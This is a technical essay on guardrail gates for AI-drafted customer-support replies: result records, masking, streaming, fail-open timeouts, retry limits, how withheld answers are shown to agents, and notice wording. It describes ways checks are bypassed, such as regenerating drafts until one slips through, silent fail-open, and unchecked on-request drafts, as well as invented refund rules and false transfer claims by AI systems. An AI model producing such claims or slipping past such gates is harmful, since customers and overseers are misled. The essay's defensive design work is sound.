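Amazon's newer interfaces also report blocks separately. In AWS's *TextMessage*, a chat message can carry an optional assessment beside its text. RubyDoc.info's *Aws::QConnect::Types::AIGuardrailAssessment* shows that this assessment holds a single true-or-false value, "blocked". Software can use it to keep a placeholder out of the reply box, but it doesn't show the support agent what was wrong. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer announces general availability of agentic CX designer* (2026) reports that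 the designer, a tool for building customer conversations, became generally available in September 2026. When a developer tests a check in the designer, AWS returns a list of violations with the name of each rule and the action it took.

A filter flag works only if software checks it. Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error* describes how Pydantic AI, a library for building on language models, handles filtered responses by default. If a model provider returns a refusal or a partial answer with a flag showing that a filter intervened, the library treats the text as ordinary output. It raises an error only when the response is empty. Developers can turn on a stricter setting that raises an error for every filtered response.

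When an output check fails, OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an exception, a named error that halts the run, so no substitute sentence comes back to send. If a developer forgets to handle the error, the program stops, which is inconvenient but hard to overlook. But the exception applies to the whole output. For the email with three questions, it would discard the sound answers about the parcel and the address along with the refund answer, unless the system checked each answer separately.

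The same gate can report a block differently depending on what calls it. Redpanda's gate returns an error with the code "guardrail_intervened" if the caller has identified itself as an autonomous AI program. An ordinary application receives the block message as if the model had written it. Redpanda does this so that the response has the format the caller's software expects. A help desk that connects as an ordinary application would therefore need its own guard against the placeholder fault.

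The best choice for a reply box is probably a structured record whose draft field is empty whenever the gate withholds an answer, so software that doesn't check the status has nothing to paste. Engineers can still use exceptions inside the gate, as long as they convert them to the same record before the help desk receives anything.

### The fields of a gate result

The record needs enough detail for software to act on it, for the support agent to finish the reply, and for someone to investigate later. Each answer gets its own entry.

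| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Question | The customer's question that the answer addresses |
| Status | Pass, pass with a warning, withhold or escalate |
| Reason code | A fixed label, or null for an ordinary pass |
| Draft | The text, or null if the gate withholds it; never a substitute sentence |
| Fingerprint | The code that ties the result to this exact draft |
| Withheld text | A reference to the text in a restricted store, not the text itself |
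| Sources | The articles and records the gate compared with the answer |
| Next step | A fixed instruction that belongs to the reason code |
| Gate version | The set of rules and thresholds the gate applied |
| Time | When the gate finished |

For the customer who asked about her parcel, a late refund and her address, the full record could look like this. The names, numbers and times are invented.

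```json
{
  "case": "48213",
  "checked_for": "front-line support",
  "gate_version": "3.2",
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:14:22Z",
  "answers": [
    {
      "question": "Where is my parcel?",
      "status": "pass",
      "reason_code": null,
      "draft": "Your parcel is at the local depot and should arrive tomorrow.",
      "fingerprint": "a41f09",
      "withheld_text": null,
      "sources": ["Carrier tracking, read at 09:14:10"],
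      "next_step": null
    },
    {
      "question": "Can I still get a refund on my earlier order?",
      "status": "withhold",
      "reason_code": "NO_SUPPORT",
      "draft": null,
      "fingerprint": null,
      "withheld_text": "store/7719",
      "sources": ["Help article 'Refunds': 30-day limit"],
      "next_step": "Read the source. If it has no answer, ask a supervisor."
    },
    {
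      "question": "How do I change my address?",
      "status": "pass",
      "reason_code": null,
      "draft": "Open 'My account', choose 'Addresses' and select 'Edit'.",
      "fingerprint": "c7720e",
      "withheld_text": null,
      "sources": ["Help article 'Change your address'"],
      "next_step": null
    }
  ]
}
```

On the human-gated path, the help-desk software would put the first and third answers in the reply box and mark the refund question as still open for the support agent. The refund entry lists the article even though the gate stopped the answer, so the agent can go straight to the 30-day limit. On the automatic path, the software could send the same two answers with a note that a colleague will reply about the refund, or pass the whole email to staff.

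The withheld text stays out of the record because anything in the record may end up in the support agent's browser and in ordinary logs. Hiding text on the screen doesn't remove it from either place. For example, the sample event log in the documentation for AWS's Agentic CX designer contains a full email address beside the masked version. Such a log is useful for investigating mistakes, but the company has to protect it as carefully as its customer records.

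The "checked_for" entry records whose access rights the gate used. If someone with fewer rights opens the case later, the software should run the personal data check again before it shows the drafts. People should write the next step for each reason code in advance, because a model asked to explain why its answer failed could invent the explanation.

Recording the gate version lets the company find every draft that passed under a rule it later corrects. The record in AWS's *GuardrailAssessment*, for example, can include the identifier and version of the check that ran.

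### Three meanings of an empty draft

An empty reply box doesn't tell the support agent whether the gate withheld an answer, the AI system had nothing to say, or something broke. All three produce the same blank space, but they call for different responses:

| What happened | Status and reason code | What the support agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The gate stopped the refund answer | Withhold, NO_SUPPORT | Find the answer or ask a supervisor |
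| The customer wrote only "Thanks, that's solved" | Pass, NO_REPLY_NEEDED | Close the case |
| The model or a lookup failed | Withhold, TECHNICAL_FAILURE | Try again or write the reply |

Model providers often omit the text when they block a response. Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses* explains that a blocked response has no content field and that a separate field gives the reason. If a help desk passes on only the content, it loses that reason, and agents can't tell a blocked response from a system failure.

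Even that separate field may not show why a reply is empty. In *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content*, a post on Google's developer forum, Haojia_Gu reported responses marked as successful and complete that contained no text, although the model had used about 1,500 tokens (pieces of text) on reasoning. Another user described intermittent empty responses when extracting text from an image, and a reply suggested relaxing the safety filters. The thread is anecdotal and doesn't establish the cause, but it shows developers having to guess whether a filter or a fault produced the blank. The gate should therefore classify any empty draft as a technical failure unless another component has explicitly recorded that no reply is needed.

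### Masked text that looks finished

Some gates remove part of an answer and let the rest through. Redpanda's gate can replace an email address with the marker {EMAIL}, and AWS's example uses "[REDACTED]". The support agent may see "We have sent the confirmation to {EMAIL}" in the reply box. Many help-desk programs use similar markers for details they fill in automatically, so the agent may assume the address will appear when the reply goes out.

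A status check can also miss masking. In AWS's documented test of a masking rule, the result lists a violation but sets "blocked" to false. That is accurate, since the rest of the text went forward, but software that checks only "blocked" will treat an altered draft as untouched. The safe default is to give every masked answer at least a warning and to block sending while a marker remains in the reply. When software misses masking, sent messages may contain brackets or odd gaps, which a simple text search can find.

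The gate should withhold the whole answer if the masked data belongs to another customer. A draft that contains a stranger's email address may also contain that stranger's delivery date, which no pattern for personal data would catch. Masking can also remove too much. Redpanda warns that structured data can contain strings that resemble personal information, so a gate might remove the tracking number the customer asked for.

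### Text that appears before the gate finishes

Many products show a language model's words as it writes them. If the help desk shows drafts this way, the support agent can read, copy or send a sentence before the gate has checked it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two settings for Bedrock, the company's service for running language models. By default, the gate checks each piece of text before it appears. The faster setting shows text immediately and, if the gate finds something inappropriate, blocks only what follows. This setting doesn't support masking personal data.

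OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* similarly warns that when text streams to the user, content that breaks a rule may appear briefly before the check reacts. Redpanda's gate can't return an error for a blocked response once streaming has begun, so it sends the block message in the stream. A support agent could see half of the refund answer followed by the placeholder. Unsupported claims are also hard to detect when checking small pieces of text, because "we accept late refunds" may depend on a condition at the end of the sentence.

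The safe default is to show nothing until the gate has finished. The delay matters little in email because the customer isn't watching. In live chat, where it matters more, the software can shorten the wait by releasing each answer as soon as the gate clears it. The parcel answer could appear while the gate is still comparing the refund answer with the help article.

Support agents will notice this fault when drafts stop mid-sentence, or change or vanish after they appear. The company can also find it by checking its logs for any draft that appeared on screen before the time recorded in its gate result.

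### Timeouts and retries

A gate sometimes can't finish its check because a service is down or the model that judges the draft takes too long. The gate *fails open* if the draft goes forward anyway, and *fails closed* if it doesn't. Products differ, and some fail open without making it obvious.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that if the Azure OpenAI filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The response has the usual success code, and only an error message inside the filter results shows that the check didn't run. In OpenAI's Guardrails library, a check that fails to run returns the same value by default as one that finds nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "fail-safe" and describes a stricter mode that raises an exception instead. If Redpanda's gate can't complete a check that it evaluates itself, it rejects the request and returns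 an error. AWS's Agentic CX designer lets the company choose whether to continue without the check or move the conversation to a safe route.

On both paths, the safe default is to hide an unchecked draft and record a technical failure. This may seem excessive when a support agent will read the draft anyway, especially during a long outage. The company could compromise by running the checks separately. Simple patterns for personal data and hostile code are quick and can run on the company's own computers, while a language model that compares the draft with its sources is more likely to time out. If the quick checks pass but the comparison doesn't finish, the company could show the draft with a warning that its claims are unchecked. If the quick checks also fail, the draft should stay hidden.

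Failing open is dangerous because it is easy to miss. Drafts still arrive on time, and fewer answers are withheld, which a manager may mistake for better drafting. The company can detect the failure by counting drafts that have no completed gate result and by regularly sending the gate a test draft that it should stop.

Retries need limits as well. Running the same check again on the same draft after a timeout is harmless. Asking the AI system for a new draft until one passes is not, because each attempt gives a faulty answer another chance to get through. Suppose no article covers late refunds, so every new draft invents a rule, and the gate catches 75% of invented rules. If the gate's mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that a false rule gets through is 25% after one attempt, 44% after two and 58% after three:

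1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

In practice the attempts would probably be similar, which would lower the figure. Even so, the software should retry automatically only after a technical failure, perhaps once or twice, and should ask for a new draft only if it has found new evidence. It should record every attempt under the same case, because several withheld drafts followed by a pass suggest that the system kept producing drafts until the gate missed a problem.

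The gate may finish checking an old draft after a retry has produced a new one or the customer has sent another message. If the software accepts whichever result arrives last, an old "pass" could release a new, faulty draft. Comparing the fingerprint prevents this. The software should also discard any draft it began before the customer's latest message.

### How BrandBastion handles flagged replies

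BrandBastion's product runs the same set of checks on both paths, with different consequences on each. BrandBastion's *How to Customize AI Safeguards [coming soon]* describes checks on both the customer's message and the drafted reply. The title labels the feature "coming soon", but the company's FAQ lists it as available on one of its paid plans.

The software always writes a draft, even when a check flags a problem. If the workflow normally sends replies automatically, the software holds the flagged draft for review. If the workflow already requires approval, the draft appears in a "Ready for Send" list with a warning, and the reviewer can dismiss it, edit it or choose "Send anyway".

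Passing the result to the editor keeps a flagged reply from going out automatically or being replaced by a substitute sentence, and it lets the reviewer send a sound answer that the check flagged by mistake. That is useful because some of the checks are broad. The check for promises and guarantees, which blocks replies that commit the company to refunds or discounts, should catch the invented 45-day rule but may also flag a correct offer of a refund within 30 days. Reviewers who see the flagged drafts can also learn which checks are too strict.

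However, the reviewer gets the same three options whatever the reason for the flag. A reply that sounds robotic and one that contains hate speech both appear in full with a warning. "Send anyway" is a reasonable choice for the robotic reply, but whatever the company's override rules, a reviewer should at least check the source before sending a reply flagged for a false refund promise. The product also lets staff approve up to 25 replies at a time from the same list. Unless the software keeps flagged replies out of these batches, a reviewer could easily approve one without noticing its warning.

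Companies can instead archive flagged replies automatically, so that they never appear for review. This suits spam, but if the software archives a flagged answer to a real question, the customer may get no reply without anyone noticing. The gate should at least leave the question open on the case.

The exemption for drafts made on request is harder to defend. A reviewer who dismisses a flagged refund answer can click "Generate" and get another with no check or warning. The same person reads both answers, which weakens BrandBastion's possible reasoning that someone who asks for a draft will read it carefully. Saved replies are also exempt but less risky because their text doesn't change each time, although one can still state a refund period that the shop has since shortened.

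## What the agent sees when an answer is withheld

When a check fails, BrandBastion shows the support agent the flagged reply, while Zendesk hides low-scoring suggestions. Products have four basic choices about what to show, which the table applies to the customer's refund question after the gate has stopped the invented 45-day rule.

| Display | What the support agent sees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
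| Nothing | The parcel and address answers, with no sign of a third | The agent forgets the refund |
| Notice only | A message that the refund answer is missing | The agent has to start from scratch |
| Notice with the text | The message and the 45-day sentence | The agent believes the sentence |
| Notice with the text on request | The message and a button that opens the sentence | The agent never opens a sound answer, or opens a false one and trusts it |

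The two closest experiments come from outside customer support. In one, people looked for animals in photographs, and in the other, clinicians treated hospital patients. Neither tested written replies, so applying their results to a support desk requires inference.

### A test with wildlife photographs

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) ran the first direct test in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They showed 198 people 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. An AI system had deferred on all 80, meaning that it was too uncertain to classify them alone and passed the decision to a person.

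Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI system had deferred, 20 with only its prediction, and 20 with both. Showing the prediction without the notice resembles giving a support agent a faulty draft with no sign that the gate had flagged it. The experiment did not test showing text only on request.

People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the deferral notice alone, the best result of the four. Guessing would have given 50%. Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people concentrate harder because it suggested that the photograph was difficult, but they leave testing this to later work, for example by timing people.

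The AI system's predictions were wrong for half of the photographs. When people saw a wrong prediction without a notice, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, worse than guessing. On the same photographs, they averaged 50.6% across the other three displays, including the one that combined the wrong prediction with a notice. The notice therefore seems to prevent much of the harm from wrong predictions, although people did best overall when they saw the notice and no prediction.

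Compared with no message, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while a right one raised it by only 5.1. Wrong predictions had a larger effect because more people disagreed with them to begin with. Without seeing a prediction, people agreed with the AI system 69.6% of the time on photographs it got right and 44.9% of the time on those it got wrong. People also followed the predictions more when they were unsure of their own judgement.

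Something similar probably happens with drafts. A correct draft about the refund rule adds little for a support agent who already knows the rule, but an incorrect draft can easily mislead an agent who doesn't.

Whether showing the text helps or hurts on balance depends on how many withheld answers are really wrong. If *w* is the share that are wrong, and the figures from the photographs applied, the losses and gains would balance when

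8.7*w* = 5.1(1 − *w*), so *w* ≈ 37%.

With the numbers assumed earlier, the gate withholds 30 faulty drafts and 48 sound ones, so 38% of the withheld drafts are faulty. On accuracy alone, showing the text would make almost no difference. But a false refund promise does the shop more harm than the loss of the few minutes an agent needs to write a correct answer, which favours hiding the text.

This calculation is only a rough guide. It uses the results for predictions without a notice, and Bondi and colleagues expect the pattern to change with the task and people's expertise. When two wildlife experts took the same test, the notice helped both, but the other effects differed.

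### Withholding one answer out of several

Each photograph came with a single question, so the AI system gave either a whole answer or none. A support email often contains several questions, and the gate may withhold only one of the answers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025, since revised) tested this kind of partial withholding, with less reassuring results.

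One study asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. It has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each needs its own treatment. An AI system scored the likelihood of each cause separately.

Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all of the AI system's scores. For the other group, the software replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". It also withheld a few correct scores, because a real gate would make such mistakes, and left the rest visible. The table gives the results for the causes that the AI system mostly got wrong.

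| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the incorrect scores brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw those scores. The difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant.

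Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have read "defers" as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Before they could continue, they had to select a statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but one check at the start may not have been enough. The visible scores may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure can attribute the breathlessness to that and has less reason to also look for pneumonia.

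Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had. People could be learning from experience what a deferral means. However, the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small for a firm comparison.

The design leaves some doubt about the cause. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the change. No group had the wrong scores removed without a notice, so the results can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of the scores still on the screen. The comparison with the wildlife study is also between different people doing different work. Partial withholding is a plausible reason for the worse result, but no experiment has compared it directly with withholding everything.

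### What this means for the refund question

The customer's email resembles the hospital cases more than the photographs. If the software removes only the refund answer, the draft looks finished because it still has a greeting, two correct answers and a polite ending. A support agent could easily approve it and forget that the customer asked about a refund.

The agent could also notice the missing answer but misinterpret it. The AI system answered two of the three questions, and the help article gives a 30-day limit, so the agent may conclude that the shop refuses late refunds. That isn't in the article, and a supervisor might approve a late refund. These predictions are inferences from treatment decisions, but they are enough to justify naming the unanswered question in the notice and explaining there that a withheld answer is not a "no".

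Reviewers can't be relied on to notice what a draft leaves out. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who reviewed faulty drafts missed omissions about as often as they missed factual errors. Using a second language model to look for gaps may not help much either. The paper tested such models as checkers of AI-written clinical notes, and five kinds of fix failed to make them usable for finding omissions in a single note.

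A simpler option is to show the list of questions from the gate result beside the reply, with the refund question marked as open. This works only if the AI system identified all three questions, so the agent still has to read the customer's email.

Hiding the whole draft, including the sound answers, makes sense only when the answers depend on each other. For example, if the parcel answer tells the customer to send the item back for a refund, the agent shouldn't see it once the gate has withheld the refund answer.

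### How a notice affects trust in the other drafts

Withholding some answers can change how people treat the ones they still see. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice every time. The other group had read that the AI system would advise only when its input was likely to help, and twice it instead displayed "No advice available."

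Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. People who rated their own financial skills highly followed it in 53.3% of those decisions if the system had sometimes withheld advice earlier, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Everyone else followed it slightly less often if advice had sometimes been withheld (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance.

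The advice in this experiment was always sound, so following it more often was an improvement. At a support desk, some faulty drafts get past the gate. An agent who regularly sees the gate stop bad answers may start to treat the absence of a notice as proof that an answer is correct. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that how people interpret missing advice depends on the reason they have been given for it. A company should therefore tell its staff which faults the gate checks for, and that it misses some of them.

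### Text on request

A button that opens the withheld text would keep the false rule out of sight by default, while letting an agent who suspects a false withhold check. However, the closest evidence suggests that few people would use the button, and that those who did might trust the text too much.

In Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people without medical training searched breast X-rays for cancers, using software that could mark suspicious areas. When the marks appeared only on request, people asked for them in 34% of trials. In a second experiment, people searched each image first, and the software always showed the marks afterwards. They missed fewer cancers overall than when the marks were there from the start, and raised no more false alarms.

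This suggests offering the button after the support agent has written an answer, so that the agent compares the withheld text with their own answer instead of starting from it. A possible drawback is that an agent who expects to open the text may write a careless first version. Kunar cites eye-tracking research in which people similarly searched less of an image when they knew the software would check it afterwards.

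People may also give more weight to advice they have asked for. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) ran two studies, with 545 participants in total, comparing people who chose when to see an AI system's prediction with people for whom software chose. When the task was to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, people who chose for themselves followed the prediction 96% of the time, compared with 85% for the other group, but the two groups were almost equally accurate. In a task with noisy images, both groups followed the predictions about equally often, and the group for whom software chose was more accurate (80% compared with 77%). An agent who chooses to open a withheld answer may therefore be more inclined to use it, at least in some tasks.

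For the refund question, the best reply may be that the agent will check with a colleague, but a confident sentence on the screen makes that reply less likely. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong. In an experiment with 863 people, AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points when nothing was at stake and by 11 points when something was.

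A company can add a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs of this kind with 199 people. The designs reduced overreliance compared with explaining the AI system's advice, but people gave the most effective ones the worst ratings. Agents who handle dozens of emails a day would probably dislike them even more, so it makes sense to reserve the extra step for answers that may be worth opening.

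### Showing the sources instead

A system can still help the support agent when it hides the text of an answer. *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, 2023) argues that when systems pass some decisions to people, people may rely too much on the answers they do get and have no help with the decisions passed to them. The paper proposes a system that instead gives the person useful information and leaves the decision to them. It reports promising but preliminary results in medical diagnosis.

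Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system that keeps more of the AI output. It reads medical reports and passes uncertain cases to a clinician with the strongest reason for a diagnosis, the strongest reason against it, and a probability. In their example, a spinal scan report describes a narrowed opening that presses on a nerve but doesn't name the condition this suggests, and the system gives that diagnosis a probability of 60%. They take their pilot study as evidence that the approach works. Their design counts against hiding all of the AI output in every case, because a clinician can check both reasons against the report.

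An unsupported refund rule is different because there is no good reason to show the agent the draft. If the gate is right, the shop's sources support nothing in the 45-day sentence. If the gate is wrong, perhaps because the draft paraphrased an article in unusual words, the article contains the answer and the agent can write it in a sentence or two. The source is enough in both cases, and the agent loses only a little time by not seeing the draft.

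That argument doesn't work for every fault. If a check timed out, the draft may be sound, and an agent who sees only the sources would have to repeat work the AI system has already done. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) proposes a system that decides for each case whether a clinician should receive AI guidance along with the decision. A help desk can use a simpler method and choose whether to show the draft based on the reason code.

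### A display rule for each reason

The table extends the earlier rules for the human-gated path. It is based on whether just reading the text can do harm and whether the support agent could learn anything from it that they couldn't learn from the sources.

| Reason | Withheld text | What appears with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Not withheld; shown with a warning | What lowered the score, if the gate recorded it |
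| No support in the sources | Hidden | The closest article, open at the relevant passage |
| Personal data | Hidden | The type of data, never the data itself |
| Offensive or violent wording | On request, as plain text | The category, and whether it came from the customer's message or the draft |
| Hostile code, or text meant to manipulate the model | Hidden | The category, and a warning about the customer's message |
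| Action beyond the system's authority | Hidden until someone approves the action | The action, and who can approve it |
| Technical failure | On request and marked as unchecked, if the checks for personal data and hostile code finished; otherwise hidden | Which step failed, and a way to retry |
| Forbidden topic | Hidden | The responsible team; its members also see the sources |
| Customer mentions self-harm or makes a threat | Hidden | The customer's own words and the emergency procedure |
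| Customer asks for a person | Hidden | The sources, so that the agent can answer without a draft |

Agents can ask to see a draft withheld for offensive wording, because filters for such wording often react to a quotation. If a customer reports that a driver threatened her, a good reply may have to mention the threat, and the agent can see at once that the draft is harmless. A false rule looks just like a true one, so the agent can't judge the 45-day rule as quickly.

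Sources need checking too. An order record may contain the same bank details that made the gate hide the draft, so the software should show only records that this agent has the right to open. When two articles contradict each other, for example because one still gives an old refund period, the notice should show both with their dates, since an agent who sees only one has no reason to doubt it.

### Writing the notice

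For the customer's email, a suitable notice would be:

> The refund question is still open. The customer asks whether she can get a refund on her earlier order after the refund period. The AI system's answer had no source, so it does not appear here. Withholding it is not a decision to refuse the refund. The "Refunds" article sets a 30-day limit and has no rule on late requests. The next step is to ask a supervisor whether the shop will make an exception.

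The notice starts with the question because that is what the agent is most likely to forget. The sentence about refusal appears in the notice itself because the clinicians' single check at the start did not prevent the extra missed treatments. Nobody has tested this wording with support agents, but Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, found that changing an AI message displayed beside a breast X-ray affected how well people detected cancers.

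Some shorter notices that a developer might write would cause trouble:

| Bad notice | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| "No response available." | The agent can't tell which question is open, or whether the system has broken down |
| "Refund request blocked." | It looks like a decision to refuse the refund |
| "The AI defers to you." | It gives no reason and no next step, and clinicians who saw similar words missed more treatments |
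| "Grounding check failed (0.41)." | Only the developer knows what the number means |
| "We could not confirm that customers have 45 days to request a refund." | It puts the false rule on the screen, and a hurried reader may remember the rule and forget the doubt |
| "Hidden because account 20417733 belongs to another customer." | It discloses the data that the gate was protecting |

A language model writing the notice can easily make the last two mistakes, because the most natural way to explain a fault is to repeat it. Fixed wording for each reason code avoids this. The software then only has to insert the customer's question, the source names and a few facts from the case, after the same access checks.

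Notices for other reasons can follow the same pattern:

- Personal data: "Delivery question still open. The AI system's answer contained contact details that you don't have access to. Look up this customer's order before you reply."
- Technical failure: "Parcel question still open. The carrier's tracking service did not respond. Try again, or check the carrier's website."
- Action beyond the system's authority: "Cancellation not done. The customer wants to cancel her order. A team leader must approve this. Don't tell her that the order is cancelled yet."
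- Offensive or violent wording: "The customer reports a threat from a driver. A filter stopped the draft because it mentions the threat. Read her message now, before you open the draft."

The notice should appear beside the reply box so that nobody can send it by accident. It should also be short. An agent who sees the same four sentences twenty times a day will stop reading them, so the software could shorten the explanation for experienced staff while keeping the question, the reason and the next step.

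### Reasons that customers shouldn't see

A block message written for customers is often designed to leave out the reason for the block, as Boomi's is. A support agent needs to know that reason to answer the customer.

In one of Boomi's examples, a company can forbid the word "guarantee" in messages about prices. Suppose the AI drafts "We guarantee this price until Friday", and the price really is valid until then. An agent who learns that the word "guarantee" caused the block can write "This price is valid until Friday" in a few seconds. If the screen shows only a general apology, the agent may think that the price is wrong or that the company doesn't allow staff to discuss it.

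Forbidden topics are even harder to guess. In Boomi's software, a language model estimates whether a customer's message falls under a forbidden topic and blocks the answer if its confidence is above 80%. The company defines each topic in a sentence and can add a few sample phrases. A question about investing in a gift card could plausibly match "investment advice". The agent can see that the match is a mistake if the notice names the topic, but otherwise might send a harmless question to the wrong team.

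The notice can mention a suspected attempt to manipulate the model without reproducing it. A company worried about employee fraud may prefer to show agents a category instead of the exact rule. But in most cases agents already have access to the shop's policies, so naming the one that stopped the draft reveals very little.

### Asking the agent for the missing facts

Sometimes the AI system can't answer because it lacks a fact that the support agent knows. The software can then prompt the agent for that fact and redraft the reply. Assembled's *Agent guidance in Copilot* describes a tool that does this inside Zendesk. When confidence in a draft is low, the tool adds a warning banner to the draft. The agent clicks the banner, reads a specific question, and types the answer as bullet points. The tool then writes a new draft for the agent to review and send.

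Assembled lists four situations in which the tool may ask the agent a question: several solutions are possible, an article is missing, sources contradict each other, or the answer depends on another system that the tool can't use. In one example, the tool asks whether the agent has processed a refund or sent a replacement, then redrafts the reply to match the agent's answer.

This is more useful than a bare notice that the answer is missing because it gives the agent a task they can finish. However, the original draft stays on the screen below the banner. If the draft states a false refund rule, the agent may read it and repeat it when filling in the requested information. It would be safer to hide the unsupported answer and show only the question and the sources until the agent has replied.

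Assembled recommends the feature especially for new staff, because it shows them which replies need a person's input. But new staff are also the least likely to know the answer, and a text box prompts them to type something anyway. The question should therefore come with an "I don't know" button that sends it to a supervisor.

The new draft has to pass the gate again, so the gate needs a rule for whether the agent's words count as a source. Assembled separates two kinds of information that the tool may request. One is what the agent has done or will do, such as sending a replacement. The agent is a good source for that, and the gate can accept the statement with the agent's name and the time. The other is general knowledge, such as the shop's rule on late refunds. A general rule should need an article or a supervisor's confirmation, because if an agent types "45 days is fine" and the gate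 accepts it as evidence, the invented rule will return in a draft that now seems to have a source.

The wording of the question can steer the agent towards the safer kind of answer. An agent who is asked "What is our policy on late refunds?" may guess at a rule that doesn't exist. "Has a supervisor approved a late refund for this order?" is a safer question because it is about one event, which an unsure agent can check before replying to the customer.

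## Writing escalation notices for staff and customers

A support agent who can't grant a late refund has to pass the question to a supervisor. The supervisor then needs a message explaining why they received the case and what they have to decide, and the customer needs one explaining who will answer her and when.

Support platforms already have separate places for notices to staff and to customers. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI systems, lets a company attach a "Private message to agent" to a transfer. In Zendesk's software, a company writes the message to the customer in one field and picks the destination in another. Intercom's *Escalate to a human* describes a field for background information that only staff see, in an internal note. Staff can also write the two messages separately by hand. GitLab's *Working on tickets*, a handbook page for the software company's support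 engineers, tells an engineer with too many cases to add an internal note, send the customer a public reply about the change, and then reassign the case. Problems arise when a language model writes one text for both readers and the software puts it in the reply box.

### "I am passing you to a human colleague"

This sentence makes sense on the automatic path, where software sends it before a person takes over. On the human-gated path, it appears in the reply box of the person who would take over.

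An AI-drafted reply may tell a customer with a refund question that the case is being transferred to "a human colleague". If the support agent sends that reply and then answers the question themselves, the statement about the transfer was false. If they send it and close the case, believing that the transfer has happened, nobody answers the customer. Even when a transfer does follow, "a human colleague" is an odd phrase in a message signed by an employee, because it suggests that the employee is a machine.

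Automated tests can miss notices that announce a transfer when none takes place. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses a language model to grade support conversations. The grader must flag any claim about an action the AI system didn't perform, but not a transfer announcement if the system had no transfer tool. That exception may suit a simulated chat, but a company that used it to test drafts would overlook these false notices.

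Customer escalation notices, like block messages, should stay out of AI drafts. The help-desk software should add the notice only after someone has accepted the case.

### When a customer notice belongs in the reply

Even when a person writes the reply, the customer needs a notice if someone else will answer or if part of the answer will come later. An agent who can get a decision from a supervisor in five minutes should wait and send one complete reply.

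When a specialist has to take over a case, GitLab's engineers tell the customer that they have asked a colleague with the relevant expertise to take it, that they have reviewed it with that colleague, and that they will stay involved. Mentioning the review should reassure a customer who expects to explain everything again. The promise to stay involved is worth making only where it's true, and at many companies the first agent never sees the case again.

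The notice should give a specific time that the receiving team can meet, rather than "as soon as possible", so that the customer knows when to ask again and the software has a deadline to check. GitLab aims to send the first reply to an urgent case within 30 minutes and later replies within four hours, while low-priority cases get 24 hours for each. The clock runs until the customer receives a public reply, even if staff add an internal note or reassign the case. If a full answer will take a while, the engineer first sends a short reply that says what will happen and when to expect an update.

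### The contents of a staff notice

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an AI system hand over the original request word for word, a record of what it did and what failed, the reason for the transfer with evidence, and next steps marked as suggestions. GitLab's *Customer Support Operations Handover Procedures* also asks for any messages the customer is still waiting for. Cisco, which sells contact-centre software, says its AI-written summaries cover the reason for the contact, the reason for the transfer and the context of the conversation, but it does not list a deadline or an owner.

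A support desk needs seven parts, in this order:

| Part | Contents | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | The question in the customer's own words | The supervisor answers a slightly different question |
| Reason code | The fixed label, the decision needed, and anything staff must not do yet | The supervisor can't tell why the case arrived |
| Facts checked | Each fact with its source and the time of the check | The supervisor repeats the checks, or trusts a guess |
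| Actions taken | Anything staff or software has already changed | The customer gets two refunds |
| Promises made | Anything the company has told the customer to expect | The next reply contradicts the last one |
| Deadline | The date and time by which the customer must have a reply | The case waits its turn |
| Owner | One named person | Everyone assumes that someone else has it |

The deadline and the owner should also fill fields on the case itself, so that software can sort by them and send reminders.

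Staff may not get an automatic summary at all. According to Intercom's *Get AI conversation summaries*, the workflow step that posts one works only if the conversation has more than three messages. The customer's email with three questions is a single message, so it would not produce a summary on its own.

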